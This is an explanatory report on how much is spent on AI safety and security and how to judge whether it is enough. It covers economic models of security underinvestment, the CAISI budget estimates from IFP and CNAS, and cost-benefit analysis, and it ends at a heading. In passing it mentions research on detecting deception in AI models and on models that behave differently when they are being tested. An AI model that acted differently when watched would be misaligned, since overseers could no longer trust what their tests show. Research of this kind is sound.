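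Adding up the table would give a misleading total because some programs are much broader than AI safety and some of the money may be counted twice. Longview's figure, for example, includes gifts that it advised other donors to make. Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, so part of that fund is company money. The Paris Peace Forum puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research at around $200 million a year, but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

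The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, far more than all of these, but it is unclear how much will go to AI resilience, or when. If a tenth of the pledge went to resilience over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, more than the Paris Peace Forum's estimate for the whole field. A total that excludes the pledge could therefore soon be far too low.

A field with few donors is also vulnerable to losing one of them. A research fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months, then closed when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Its grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to replace it.

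### Who pays for independent research on AI and cyberattacks?

The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA examined who pays people outside the AI companies to anticipate how AI will help hackers. They consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and found a gap between AI safety funding and cybersecurity funding. Foundations that support AI safety seldom fund cybersecurity, and public cybersecurity programs rarely cover the abilities of AI models.

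Governments are starting to take an interest, but they often don't fund outside researchers. Germany, Japan and the United States have set up model-testing bodies that don't fund external research. Italy has set aside up to €1 billion in venture capital for AI and cybersecurity companies. Britain has one of the most developed grant programs. Canada's national research council and electronic intelligence agency jointly fund projects worth several million dollars each, and researchers can publish the results.

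The white paper lists five obstacles to the research. Cybersecurity experts study past attacks, while AI safety researchers try to anticipate abilities that models don't have yet, so the two groups often disagree about what the threat is. Their tests are hard to compare or repeat. Independent researchers depend on AI companies for access to the best models, and a company can withdraw it. They also need a lot of computing power, because models perform better at hacking when given longer to work, so a poorly funded tester may conclude that a model is safer than it is. Finally, people who understand both AI and hacking can earn more at the companies they would be examining.

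Slow grants make this worse. One American funder said it takes at least about five months to get from a call for proposals to payment. As of early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time researchers receive money to study today's models, new models may already handle tasks twice as long. Funders could choose by lottery among proposals that pass a quality check, as one European foundation has done. This would at least avoid long arguments over proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank.

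The Paris Peace Forum concludes that the main problem is how funders distribute money, more than a shortage of it. Its findings only partly support this. Faster decisions and mixed review panels would help researchers whose work crosses fields, but computing power and competitive salaries mostly require money. The Forum is also building a coalition to coordinate funders, so it has some stake in this conclusion. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the American advocacy group ARI, puts more weight on the amount of funding. ARI considers philanthropic funding too limited in size and scope and wants Congress to pay for research on making AI reliable.

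### Comparing these sums with total AI investment

According to a Paris Peace Forum white paper, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested each year in making AI more capable. That ratio is inconsistent with the paper's own figures of $200 million in philanthropic funding and hundreds of billions of dollars a year in capabilities investment. At 400 to 1, $200 million would correspond to only $80 billion in capabilities investment. If that investment were $300 billion, the ratio would be 1,500 to 1.

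Both versions of the ratio leave out what companies and governments spend on protection. Adding only the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety computing would lower the 1,500 figure to between 250 and 345. Because one uncertain estimate for one company can change the ratio this much, it is weak evidence of whether the world spends enough on protection.

Company safety teams may have far more money than independent researchers, but they can't provide an outside check on their employer. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI's computing costs about $137 million a day, so a full year of philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research would pay for roughly a day and a half. Independent researchers don't need to match that spending, since testing a model takes much less computing power than building one. But they can't expect to build frontier models to study, so they will probably keep depending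 on companies for access.

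## Why might companies spend less than society needs?

A company pays the full cost of protecting its AI systems but suffers only part of the harm when the protection fails. The budget that is best for its owners can therefore be much smaller than the one that is best for everyone. In simple models, economists can calculate the difference from how much of the loss falls on outsiders and how much risk each extra dollar removes, but nobody has measured either well for AI.

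### The best budget for the company

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, created the standard model of this decision. A firm has some information to protect. Without extra security, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone tries one, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z on extra security, an attack succeeds with a lower probability, S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximize the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

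(v − S(z, v))L − z

Each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before, so a firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an AI company would lose $1 billion (L) if a thief copied its model weights. Someone is certain to try, and without extra security the attempt has a 20 percent chance (v) of succeeding. In one of the formulas Gordon and Loeb use, spending z on security lowers that chance to S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. If α is 0.05 per $1 million, the first $20 million halves the chance of theft to 10 percent, but the next $20 million lowers it only to 6.7 percent. The budget that minimizes security spending plus expected loss is (√(αvL) − 1)/α. Here αvL is 10, so the company should spend about $43 million.

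That is 22 percent of the $200 million expected loss. With this formula, the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss, whatever the value of α. For two broader families of formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget stays below 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, and it is often well below that limit.

### When the 37 percent limit fails

Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) report in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that two mathematicians extended the 37 percent result to many other formulas, but it isn't universal. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that meet the original conditions but have a best budget close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the best budget came close to 100 percent. This can happen when a firm can remove nearly all of a risk for a fixed sum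 and each dollar removes about as much risk as the last. If $190 million would eliminate an expected loss of $200 million, the firm's best budget is the full $190 million.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts, with no fixed costs. But some protection against state attackers comes in large pieces, such as a shielded building. Suppose the only effective measure is a $300 million building that cuts the chance of theft from 20 to 4 percent. It would save the company only $160 million in expected losses, so the company would not build it.

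Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. The firm in their model is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100 billion would probably consider the gamble worse, and Gordon and Loeb note that more cautious firms should spend more. Many people who want more spending on AI protection are worried about the kind of loss this model excludes.

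A low budget can also be the right one. In one of the two families of formulas, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend little or nothing on it. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm's plan to sell one of its divisions, because the news can leak from too many places. Some AI know-how may be just as hard to contain.

### Losses that fall on other people

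Suppose the theft in the earlier example would cause $5 billion in total losses. The company still loses $1 billion, and the other $4 billion falls on people the thief harms with the stolen model. That $4 billion is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Putting $5 billion into the same formula gives a best budget of about $121 million.

In the table, total cost means security spending plus the expected loss that remains.

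| Security spending | Chance of theft | Total cost to the company | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| $20 million | 10% | $120 million | $520 million |
| $43 million | 6.3% | $106 million | $360 million |
| $80 million | 4% | $120 million | $280 million |
| $121 million | 2.8% | $149 million | $263 million |
| $200 million | 1.8% | $218 million | $291 million |

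Once the company has spent $43 million, another $1 million would lower the chance of a theft by about 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $1 million to the company and $5 million to society as a whole. The company has no selfish reason to spend more, although another $78 million would prevent about $175 million of expected losses.

The total loss is five times the company's own loss, but counting all of it makes the best budget less than three times as large, because each extra dollar spent on security prevents less loss than the one before. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues added externalities to their model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015). They found that outside losses raise the best budget by at most 37 percent of the expected outside loss. In this example, the best budget rises by $78 million, far below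 the limit of $294 million. This limit depends on the same kinds of assumptions as the original limit, so it could fail for the same reasons.

The shortfall depends heavily on α, the productivity of security spending. If α were ten times its value in the original example, the company should spend $18 million and the best budget for everyone would be $43 million, a shortfall of $25 million. If α were a tenth of its original value, the company should spend nothing, while the best budget for everyone would be $247 million. The shortfall can therefore be largest where protection is expensive, as it is against state attackers. But if α were a fiftieth of its original value, the best budget for everyone would also be zero.

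Some evidence suggests that outside losses from cyberattacks can be this large. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied what they call the most damaging cyberattack in history. Disruption spread from the firms attacked to their customers, and this amplified the initial drop in profits four-fold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Theft of an AI model would cause harm in other ways, so the ratio may not apply. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concludes that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. Because such underinvestment is rational, better information about cyber risks would not by itself persuade a company to pay for protecting strangers.

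### Why more capable AI needs more defense

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the amount a firm stands to lose is fixed, but a firm's decisions about AI can change that amount. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses both how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider use gives attackers more ways in. More capable AI is more productive, but firms may also let it see more data and take more actions, so an attacker who hijacks it can do more damage.

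In this model, the best amount of defense for each unit of AI in use is √(λθ) − 1, where θ is the AI's capability and λ is the severity of losses from a breach. If λ is 2, an AI system with a capability of 2 needs one unit of defense, and one with a capability of 8 needs three. A budget that was adequate for last year's AI may therefore be too small for this year's, even if the firm hasn't expanded its use of AI.

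Better AI can also lead a firm to use less of it. In Choi's illustration for health care, where breaches are expensive, the best level of use falls by a third as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises again as the productivity gains overtake the security costs. These figures are not forecasts but illustrative units, which Choi scaled using the average cost of a data breach in each industry.

Adding harm to outsiders gives a surprising result. Consider a financial firm whose breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the firm. Choi's formulas give these choices:

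| | Best for the firm | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use | 1.84 | 0.53 |
| Defense per unit of AI | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Total defense | 1.07 | 0.65 |

The firm gives each unit of AI less than half the defense it should have, yet its total security budget is about 60 percent too high because it uses far more AI than would be best for everyone. An analyst who looked only at total budgets would miss the shortfall per unit. If a regulator could limit the firm's use of AI but not set its security spending, the best limit would be even stricter, at 0.26 units.

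All of this assumes that more capable AI gets wider access because firms' controls haven't kept up. Choi says this is true of some firms and cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The survey doesn't show that more capable agents get more privileges. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, extra capability no longer raises the damage from a breach, and the best amount of defense per unit stops rising. The model is also about firms that use AI, so it applies only loosely to a developer guarding its weights.

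### Spending enough to deter an attacker

Attackers can look at a company's defenses and decide whether an attack is worth the effort. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model this decision in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds. Here the defender moves first and pays to find weaknesses before an attacker does, to repair them faster after a break-in, or both. The attacker then chooses how hard to search for them.

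The attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher if a break-in is worth more to the attacker or if weaknesses are easier to find, and lower if searching costs more. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, the threshold is 4 and both rates start at 1, where the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling both rates or quadrupling either one would stop the attacks.

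But deterrence may cost the defender more than it is worth. In one of their cases, raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5, raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a break-in lasts. The defender does best by spending about 1.4 and accepting a one-in-three chance of a break-in. Its total expected cost is then 3.0, whereas full deterrence would cost 3.4.

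Majumdar and Chavan don't include outside losses, but these are easy to add to their formulas. Suppose everyone together loses 40 per unit of time, five times what the defender loses. By stopping short of deterrence, the defender saves 0.4 but exposes other people to an expected loss of 6.5. Spending another 2.0 would have ended the attacks and saved everyone together about 8.2.

A state may be much harder to deter. If a break-in were worth ten times as much to the attacker, deterrence would cost about 18. Spending less and accepting some break-ins would then be cheaper overall, even counting the losses to outsiders.

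Majumdar and Chavan also assume that attackers know how good the defenses are, and that they benefit only until the defender repairs the weakness. The second assumption is reasonable when someone has hijacked an AI agent, but not when someone has stolen a model's weights. The thief keeps the copy after the company repairs the weakness, so faster repairs would do less to discourage the attempt.

A deterred attacker may also choose another victim. If thieves would accept any leading model and pick the least protected one, part of the benefit a company gets from better security comes from shifting the theft to a competitor. Companies could then spend more on this kind of security than is best for society.

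### Competition and shared research

Good security can delay a product, and a company that delays may lose customers to one that doesn't. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers may put even less into security if they believe their competitors are neglecting it. The study also cites former employees of leading developers, who said their companies were careless about safety and security because they didn't want to slow down.

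Suppose two developers are each considering a security measure that is worth $100 million to a company that adopts it but delays its next model by two months. If both adopt it, neither falls behind, but if only one does, it loses $300 million in sales to the other. Each company is better off skipping the measure whatever the other does, so both skip it and miss out on $100 million each. This would happen even if a security failure harmed no outsiders.

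The pressure is real but not irresistible. Anthropic, for example, was willing to pause most new product features in April 2026.

Guards protect one company's data center, but every developer can use a published method for detecting deception in AI models. Economists call such research a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and its results would be worth $30 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $150 million, but none would pay for the project alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others to fund it. A company could keep its results secret to gain an advantage, but then its competitors would have to repeat the work or do without.

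Companies can share the cost, as several did with the AI Safety Fund, but competition law may make them wary of cooperating too closely. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recommends that the government clarify when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety.

Some safety research also improves the product, so a company has a reason to do it even if others later copy the method. The public-good argument is strongest for research that no customer would notice, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

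### Do trade secrets, customers and liability solve the problem?

There are several reasons to think that companies already have enough motive to protect their systems. In each case, the reason is that companies may bear more of the loss than the earlier example assumed. The next table shows how much difference this would make to the company with a $5 billion total loss.

| Company's share of the loss | Company's best budget |
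|---|---|
| 20% | $43 million |
| 40% | $69 million |
| 60% | $90 million |
| 80% | $106 million |
| 100% | $121 million |

A company can spend nearly the right amount without bearing the whole loss. If it bears 80 percent of the loss, it spends only $15 million too little.

Trade secrets are probably the best of these reasons. An AI company's weights and know-how are among its most valuable possessions, and Mitch and colleagues note that many leading developers have the money and expertise to protect them. Several have also published commitments to strengthen their security as their models improve. If a competitor stole a model and took the company's customers, the company would bear much of the loss itself. But a criminal gang that used the model for cyberattacks might not take any customers. The trade-secret argument therefore applies more to commercial espionage than to the thefts that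 most worry governments, and it hardly applies to misuse by paying customers, who don't need to steal anything.

Customers can also demand security, but some can do so more easily than others. CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't tell how safe a product is. When a company uses its most capable models only internally, there are no customers to demand security, and outsiders may not know what the models can do. Customers also mainly want protection for themselves. A bank will ask whether an AI company keeps the bank's data private, but has less reason to ask whether the company's model would help a stranger make a weapon.

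Liability could make a company pay for harm to outsiders. If the company in the example had to compensate outsiders for half of their losses, its share of the total loss would rise from 20 to 60 percent, and its best budget would rise from $43 million to $90 million. This would close more than half of the shortfall. CNAS wants legislators to decide in advance who is liable for AI misuse and misalignment, rather than leave the question to the courts after an incident.

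Liability is weakest for the largest harms. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to prevent the last $80 billion. Victims may also not be able to prove which model an attacker used, especially if a thief copied it years earlier.

Insurance helps if insurers charge less to companies with better security, because a company then saves money as soon as it improves. CNAS recommends that the government support a market for AI insurance. But if insurers can't judge a company's security and charge everyone the same, insurance could lead companies to spend even less on security, since an insured company loses less from a breach. Insurers also have little past data for pricing rare disasters. CNAS wants companies to disclose more about their risks, which would help insurers as well as customers and investors.

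### Security rules in other industries

Governments and industry groups have often decided that these motives weren't enough. Mitch and colleagues compared the security rules for several American industries and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that the rules had three main purposes.

Rules in the nuclear and chemical industries are meant to prevent catastrophes that would mostly harm people outside the company. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical facility. Health care rules protect patients' records, and similar rules cover government data that contractors hold. Electricity and payment card companies adopted common standards because one careless member could endanger the whole network.

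The case for AI security rules is most similar to the case for security rules at nuclear and chemical plants. But there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing major harm to society, so it is hard to judge how strict the rules should be.

Rules alone have not always changed what companies do. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after a huge blackout. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, with as few as 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose. The chemical program went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and the government lost its power to enforce the program when the law expired in 2023.

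The comparison can't show how much companies underspend. Mitch and colleagues looked only at industries that have security rules, and a rule means that someone thought the market had failed, but they could have been wrong. Mitch and colleagues also found too little public data to tell which approach produces the best security.

For AI, they describe four options, from government-enforced rules to voluntary cooperation. They expect government enforcement to provide the most security but cost the industry the most, and warn that strict rules could keep small companies out of the market. Common standards help when companies are racing each other, because each company has less to fear from a delay if it trusts that its competitors must meet the same standard.

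That trust depends on enforcement. Suppose the government required the company in the earlier example to spend $121 million on security. The company would be about $43 million better off if it kept to its preferred budget instead. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed $430 million to make compliance worthwhile.

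## How do analysts compare a budget with the task it must pay for?

The most direct test of a budget is to list the work an agency has to do, estimate its cost, and compare the total with the money available. IFP did this for CAISI and concluded that the agency needs $84 million a year, more than five times its operating budget of $15 million. Readers can reproduce most of that figure from IFP's published assumptions, and it depends more on how many people CAISI needs than on what each one costs. Other benchmarks, such as another country's budget or a fixed share of research spending, are quicker to calculate but much less closely tied to what an agency needs.

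### From a list of tasks to $84 million

IFP took CAISI's tasks from the AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's 2025 announcement of the agency's new role, and sorted them into four workstreams.

| Workstream | Main tasks | Cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, run hackathons, work with DARPA | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | Build tests for weapons risks and hidden backdoors, write standards for secure government data centers | $24.6 million | 70 |
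| Monitor AI and run tests | Test American and foreign models, study how other countries use AI | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and coordinate | Represent the United States in standards bodies, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | | $52.0 million | 148 |

The last column follows from IFP's cost per employee. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, for a total of about $351,000. The multiplier is close to NIST's own. Each workstream's cost is almost exactly a whole multiple of that total, so the four amounts appear to include only staff costs.

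IFP calculates the remaining costs as proportions of earlier figures. It allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which adds 15 to 25 people and brings staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. Overhead adds 10 percent, raising the total to between $63 million and $67 million. Contracts and grants add 10 percent of that total and computing adds 8 percent of it, which brings the full estimate to between $74 million and $79 million.

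This is $5 million to $10 million less than the published figure of $84 million. To reach that figure with the same percentages, CAISI would need about 36 support staff, or one for every four technical employees, and a workforce of 184. IFP may have counted leaders separately. The 10 percent for overhead may also count some costs twice, since the multiplier of 1.8 already covers internal costs. Without the 10 percent, $84 million would fall to about $76 million.

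In its summary, the Institute for Progress puts the need at "at least" $84 million, but in its appendix it puts the cost at "up to" $84 million. The institute's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* repeats "at least", so a reader could easily mistake the top of a range for the minimum.

### How large is the gap?

IFP also priced a "limited" CAISI at $26 million a year. By the same method, it would employ about 57 people, who would run the core tests for weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors, write basic standards and meet with industry twice a year. They would have no time for hackathons or joint work with DARPA, and could do little to help set up the planned center for sharing AI threat warnings. The $84 million "equipped" version would do all of this and test more models, more often.

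| Money available | Amount | Gap for limited version | Gap for equipped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | $16 million | $74 million |
| Fiscal 2026 operating budget | $15 million | $11 million | $69 million |
| House authorization bill | $20 million | $6 million | $64 million |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | None | $57 million |

The President's request would pay for the limited version with $1 million to spare. The administration and IFP may therefore agree about costs but disagree about how much CAISI should do. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

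The $15 million baseline is slightly high because it includes part of a loan. CNAS notes that agencies usually must repay such loans in full over five years, but it could not tell which account NIST was using for the repayments. If they come out of CAISI's appropriation, CAISI has about $2 million less to spend each year.

### Varying the salary and the headcount

The next table applies IFP's percentages to three workforces and three costs per employee. The middle workforce, 100 people, is the one CNAS proposes.

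| Total staff | $270,000 each | $351,000 each | $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | $20 million | $26 million | $33 million |
| 100 | $35 million | $46 million | $58 million |
| 184 | $64 million | $84 million | $107 million |

The lowest cost, $270,000 for one NIST employee, comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), an estimate for a bill about voluntary AI guidelines. Specialists who can test frontier models probably cost more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such people could easily earn more at private companies. The highest cost corresponds to a salary of $250,000.

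Assuming the most expensive employees instead of the cheapest raises the total by two-thirds, while assuming the largest workforce instead of the smallest more than triples it. The headcount is also harder to verify than the salary. IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so its engineers can move on to other work. If models become too capable for the tests within months, those engineers will have to keep building tests.

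Some tasks have no correct headcount. IFP describes testing for backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem that many more people could work on before returns diminished. Choosing to assign 10 people or 50 is a decision about how much effort to make, and neither number guarantees a working test.

The computing budget is another weak point, because IFP sets it as a percentage of staff and overhead costs. In the equipped version, it comes to about $5.7 million a year. By the rough calculation earlier, Anthropic's safety research uses two to three times that much computing in a week. If CAISI needed five times as much computing as IFP assumes but no more staff, the total would rise to about $107 million.

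### The CNAS estimate

In November 2025, several months before IFP's report, CNAS proposed a budget of $59.2 million a year for CAISI. The IFP column below uses the rebuilt figures.

| | CNAS | IFP, equipped version |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | About 184 |
| Cost per employee | $342,000 | $351,000 |
| Staff costs | $34.2 million | About $65 million |
| Extra overhead | None | About $6 million |
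| Contracts and grants | $20 million, including events and travel | About $7 million |
| Computing | $5 million | About $6 million |
| Total | $59.2 million | $84 million |

The two estimates of cost per employee are close because both organizations started near the top of the federal pay scale and added 80 percent. Since they used the same method, their agreement is only weak evidence that the cost is right.

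CNAS proposes a smaller staff and much more outside work than IFP does, so its total budget comes to $592,000 per employee, compared with about $456,000 for IFP. At the CNAS rate, IFP's workforce of 184 would cost $109 million. CNAS also assigns staff mostly in round numbers, with ten experts each for cyberattacks, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and ten more for "other" work. These numbers look like sensible guesses about team size, and CNAS doesn't derive them from the number of tests each team would run.

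### Can advocates price a task that they defined themselves?

IFP and CNAS both want a larger CAISI, and each decided both what the agency should do and what that would cost. An organization in that position can reach a high total without saying anything false by choosing the higher of two reasonable assumptions each time. IFP consulted people at leading AI testing organizations, who know the work well but are also likely to think it important. CNAS received funding for its report from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, though CNAS says it kept sole control of the content.

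Robusto (2025), in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, urged Congress to grant NIST's own request for another $47.7 million for AI work. An agency knows its workload better than any think tank does, but it too has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

The best reply to this objection is that IFP and CNAS published their assumptions, so a skeptic can replace them. Someone who thinks 100 people are enough, and uses the Congressional Budget Office's cost per person, gets $35 million instead of $84 million. Even the smallest and cheapest workforce in the salary and headcount table costs more than $15 million, so the case that CAISI has too little money for even a limited version of these tasks is fairly strong. The size of the gap is much less certain, ranging from $5 million to $92 million in the same table.

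Checking the arithmetic doesn't settle whether the government should take on the tasks. The Action Plan recommends them but doesn't legally require agencies to carry them out. It also covers much more than protection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, nearly two-fifths of its recommendations involve the Commerce Department, whose duties range from identifying security risks to promoting AI exports. In IFP's estimate, the workstream for sharing findings and coordinating includes making American standards the global default. Leaving out that workstream would lower the total to about $68 million, although some of its work helps protect people.

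Lawmakers can also change the task without changing the money. At its June meeting, the House Science Committee assigned CAISI the added task of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, but left the authorization at $20 million a year. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have CAISI certify the organizations that audit AI companies. In July, Representative Obernolte told Kratsios that the need was probably closer to $100 million a year, the sum in his withdrawn amendment, but he gave no breakdown.

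The Congressional Budget Office is the obvious neutral body to estimate what the work would cost, but it hasn't done so. In *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), the office gave no spending estimate for a House bill that would have created an AI center at NIST and authorized $10 million for it, or for a Senate bill on AI research and testing. When the office does publish a figure, it often starts from the amount in the bill. For a biosecurity bill that authorized $5 million a year for five years, it expected NIST to spend $23 million within that period and the rest later. That estimate covers how fast NIST would spend the money, not whether $5 million a year is the right amount.

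Support for a larger CAISI extends beyond the groups that estimated its cost. Kratsios agreed that the agency could use more resources, and *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argues that it needs more capacity.

### Britain's share of government spending

IFP's figure of $850 million a year is the amount that would match Britain's share of government spending. It is not a valid measure of need, because testing doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government, and there is no particular evidence that Britain chose the right amount.

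The $850 million figure also looks high. It is 0.012 percent of federal spending, which is about $7 trillion a year. The same share of British public spending, which is roughly £1.3 trillion, would be about £160 million a year, more than the £120 million AISI received in the October package. If the institute's yearly budget was really £80 million, the American equivalent would be $425 million.

Choosing a different country for comparison changes the answer even more. Canada's AI Safety Institute gets C$10 million a year out of federal spending of around C$540 billion. The same share of US federal spending would be about $130 million a year.

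### The $32 billion target for federal research

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defense, recommended that the government double its non-defense AI research funding every year. Funding would have reached $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an article from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Those figures imply a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021.

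Actual spending was about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes federal investment as about a tenth of the $32 billion target. If the paper uses the 2025 spending figure, the fair comparison is with that year's $16 billion target, of which spending was about a fifth.

Repeated doubling sets a rate of growth without adding up the cost of particular projects. It would measure need only if someone had shown that there was enough worthwhile research to use the money each year. The target is even less useful for judging protection, because its purpose was American leadership in AI, and the government could meet it while spending most of the money on making AI more capable. If robustness and safety received 6 percent of the money, the share FAS found in its sample of NSF grants, they would get about $1.9 billion of the $32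 billion.

CSIS concedes that the original target may no longer be feasible. Its better argument for public research, which doesn't depend on the target, is that companies have little short-term reason to fund work such as interpretability and privacy.

### A third of research budgets for safety

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers proposed that AI companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The fraction reflects the priority they give safety and isn't based on the cost of specific projects. Its main advantage is that safety spending grows with AI research budgets. If every advance in capability creates new dangers to study, a fixed sum soon becomes too small.

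Under the rule, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research computing from about 6 percent to 33 percent. The earlier rough calculation put the cost of the current share at $670 million to $1 billion a year, and the same method gives $3.7 billion to $5.6 billion for the higher share. A third of the federal government's non-defense AI research spending would be about $1.1 billion, or 13 times IFP's budget for CAISI.

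The rule would measure need well if safety problems grew in proportion to research spending, but nobody has shown that they do. A company can also comply without funding more safety research. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on AI research, including $600 million on safety. It could raise safety spending to $3.3 billion, or it could cut all its other research to $1.2 billion and leave safety spending unchanged, which might still reduce danger by slowing the company down. It could also relabel product work as safety work, which is easy because the two overlap.

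### Ratios and other striking comparisons

Frazier and Rozenshtein make the same kind of comparison as the Paris Peace Forum's 400-to-1 ratio. They cite a CNAS analysis in which private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every public dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program that gives researchers and teachers computing power and data. They call parity unrealistic and unnecessary, but argue that a gap this large suggests too little investment in basic research.

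A ratio can measure need only if the analyst knows what the right ratio would be. Doubling the program's funding would cut the ratio from 23,000 to 11,500, which would be just as hard to interpret. CNAS notes that CAISI received 0.00014 percent of the federal budget in fiscal 2025. With IFP's full $84 million, the share would be about 0.0012 percent, which still looks tiny. This comparison can't identify a funding gap, because it makes the budget look inadequate both before and after an eightfold increase.

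IFP also compares its $84 million with the price of one F-35 fighter jet and with slightly less than an hour of military spending. These comparisons show that the country can clearly afford the program, but not whether the program would be useful.

Evidence of unmet demand is more informative. NAIRR supported more than 600 research and education projects in its two-year pilot, and Frazier and Rozenshtein say it meets only a fraction of the demand. Some demand for free computing will always go unmet, so counting every unmet request would exaggerate the need. Congress could instead compare the budget with the total cost of the projects that reviewers rated highly but turned away for lack of computing.

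## What does cost-benefit analysis say society should spend?

Economists use cost-benefit analysis to estimate whether an agency's tasks are worth their price, by comparing the money spent with the harm it would prevent. In the best-known analysis of this kind for AI, the Stanford economist Charles Jones concludes that the United States should probably spend at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on preventing human extinction. But his formulas appear to leave out most of the cost, and when all of it is included, the best budget under the main assumptions falls to zero.

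Break-even analysis is less demanding because it estimates only what a given program would have to achieve to justify its cost, not the ideal budget. For example, a $10 billion research program would pay for itself if AI caused $20 billion of damage a year and, after a five-year wait, the research prevented 13 percent of that damage for five years.

### The pandemic and the price of a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Americans responded by cutting back economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4 percent. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be worthwhile.

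Jones is wary of relying too heavily on this comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. An earlier study by Jones and two colleagues assumed a death rate of 0.44 percent and found that society would have been willing to pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. People could also see the disease killing their neighbors, whereas the AI catastrophe has never happened.

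The cost-benefit calculation depends on the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Because the payment protects decades of remaining life, it makes sense to spread it over 10 to 20 years, which comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. That would be a fair price for removing the whole risk, but spending would probably remove only some of it, so Jones has to adjust for that.

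### From three guesses to 1.8 percent

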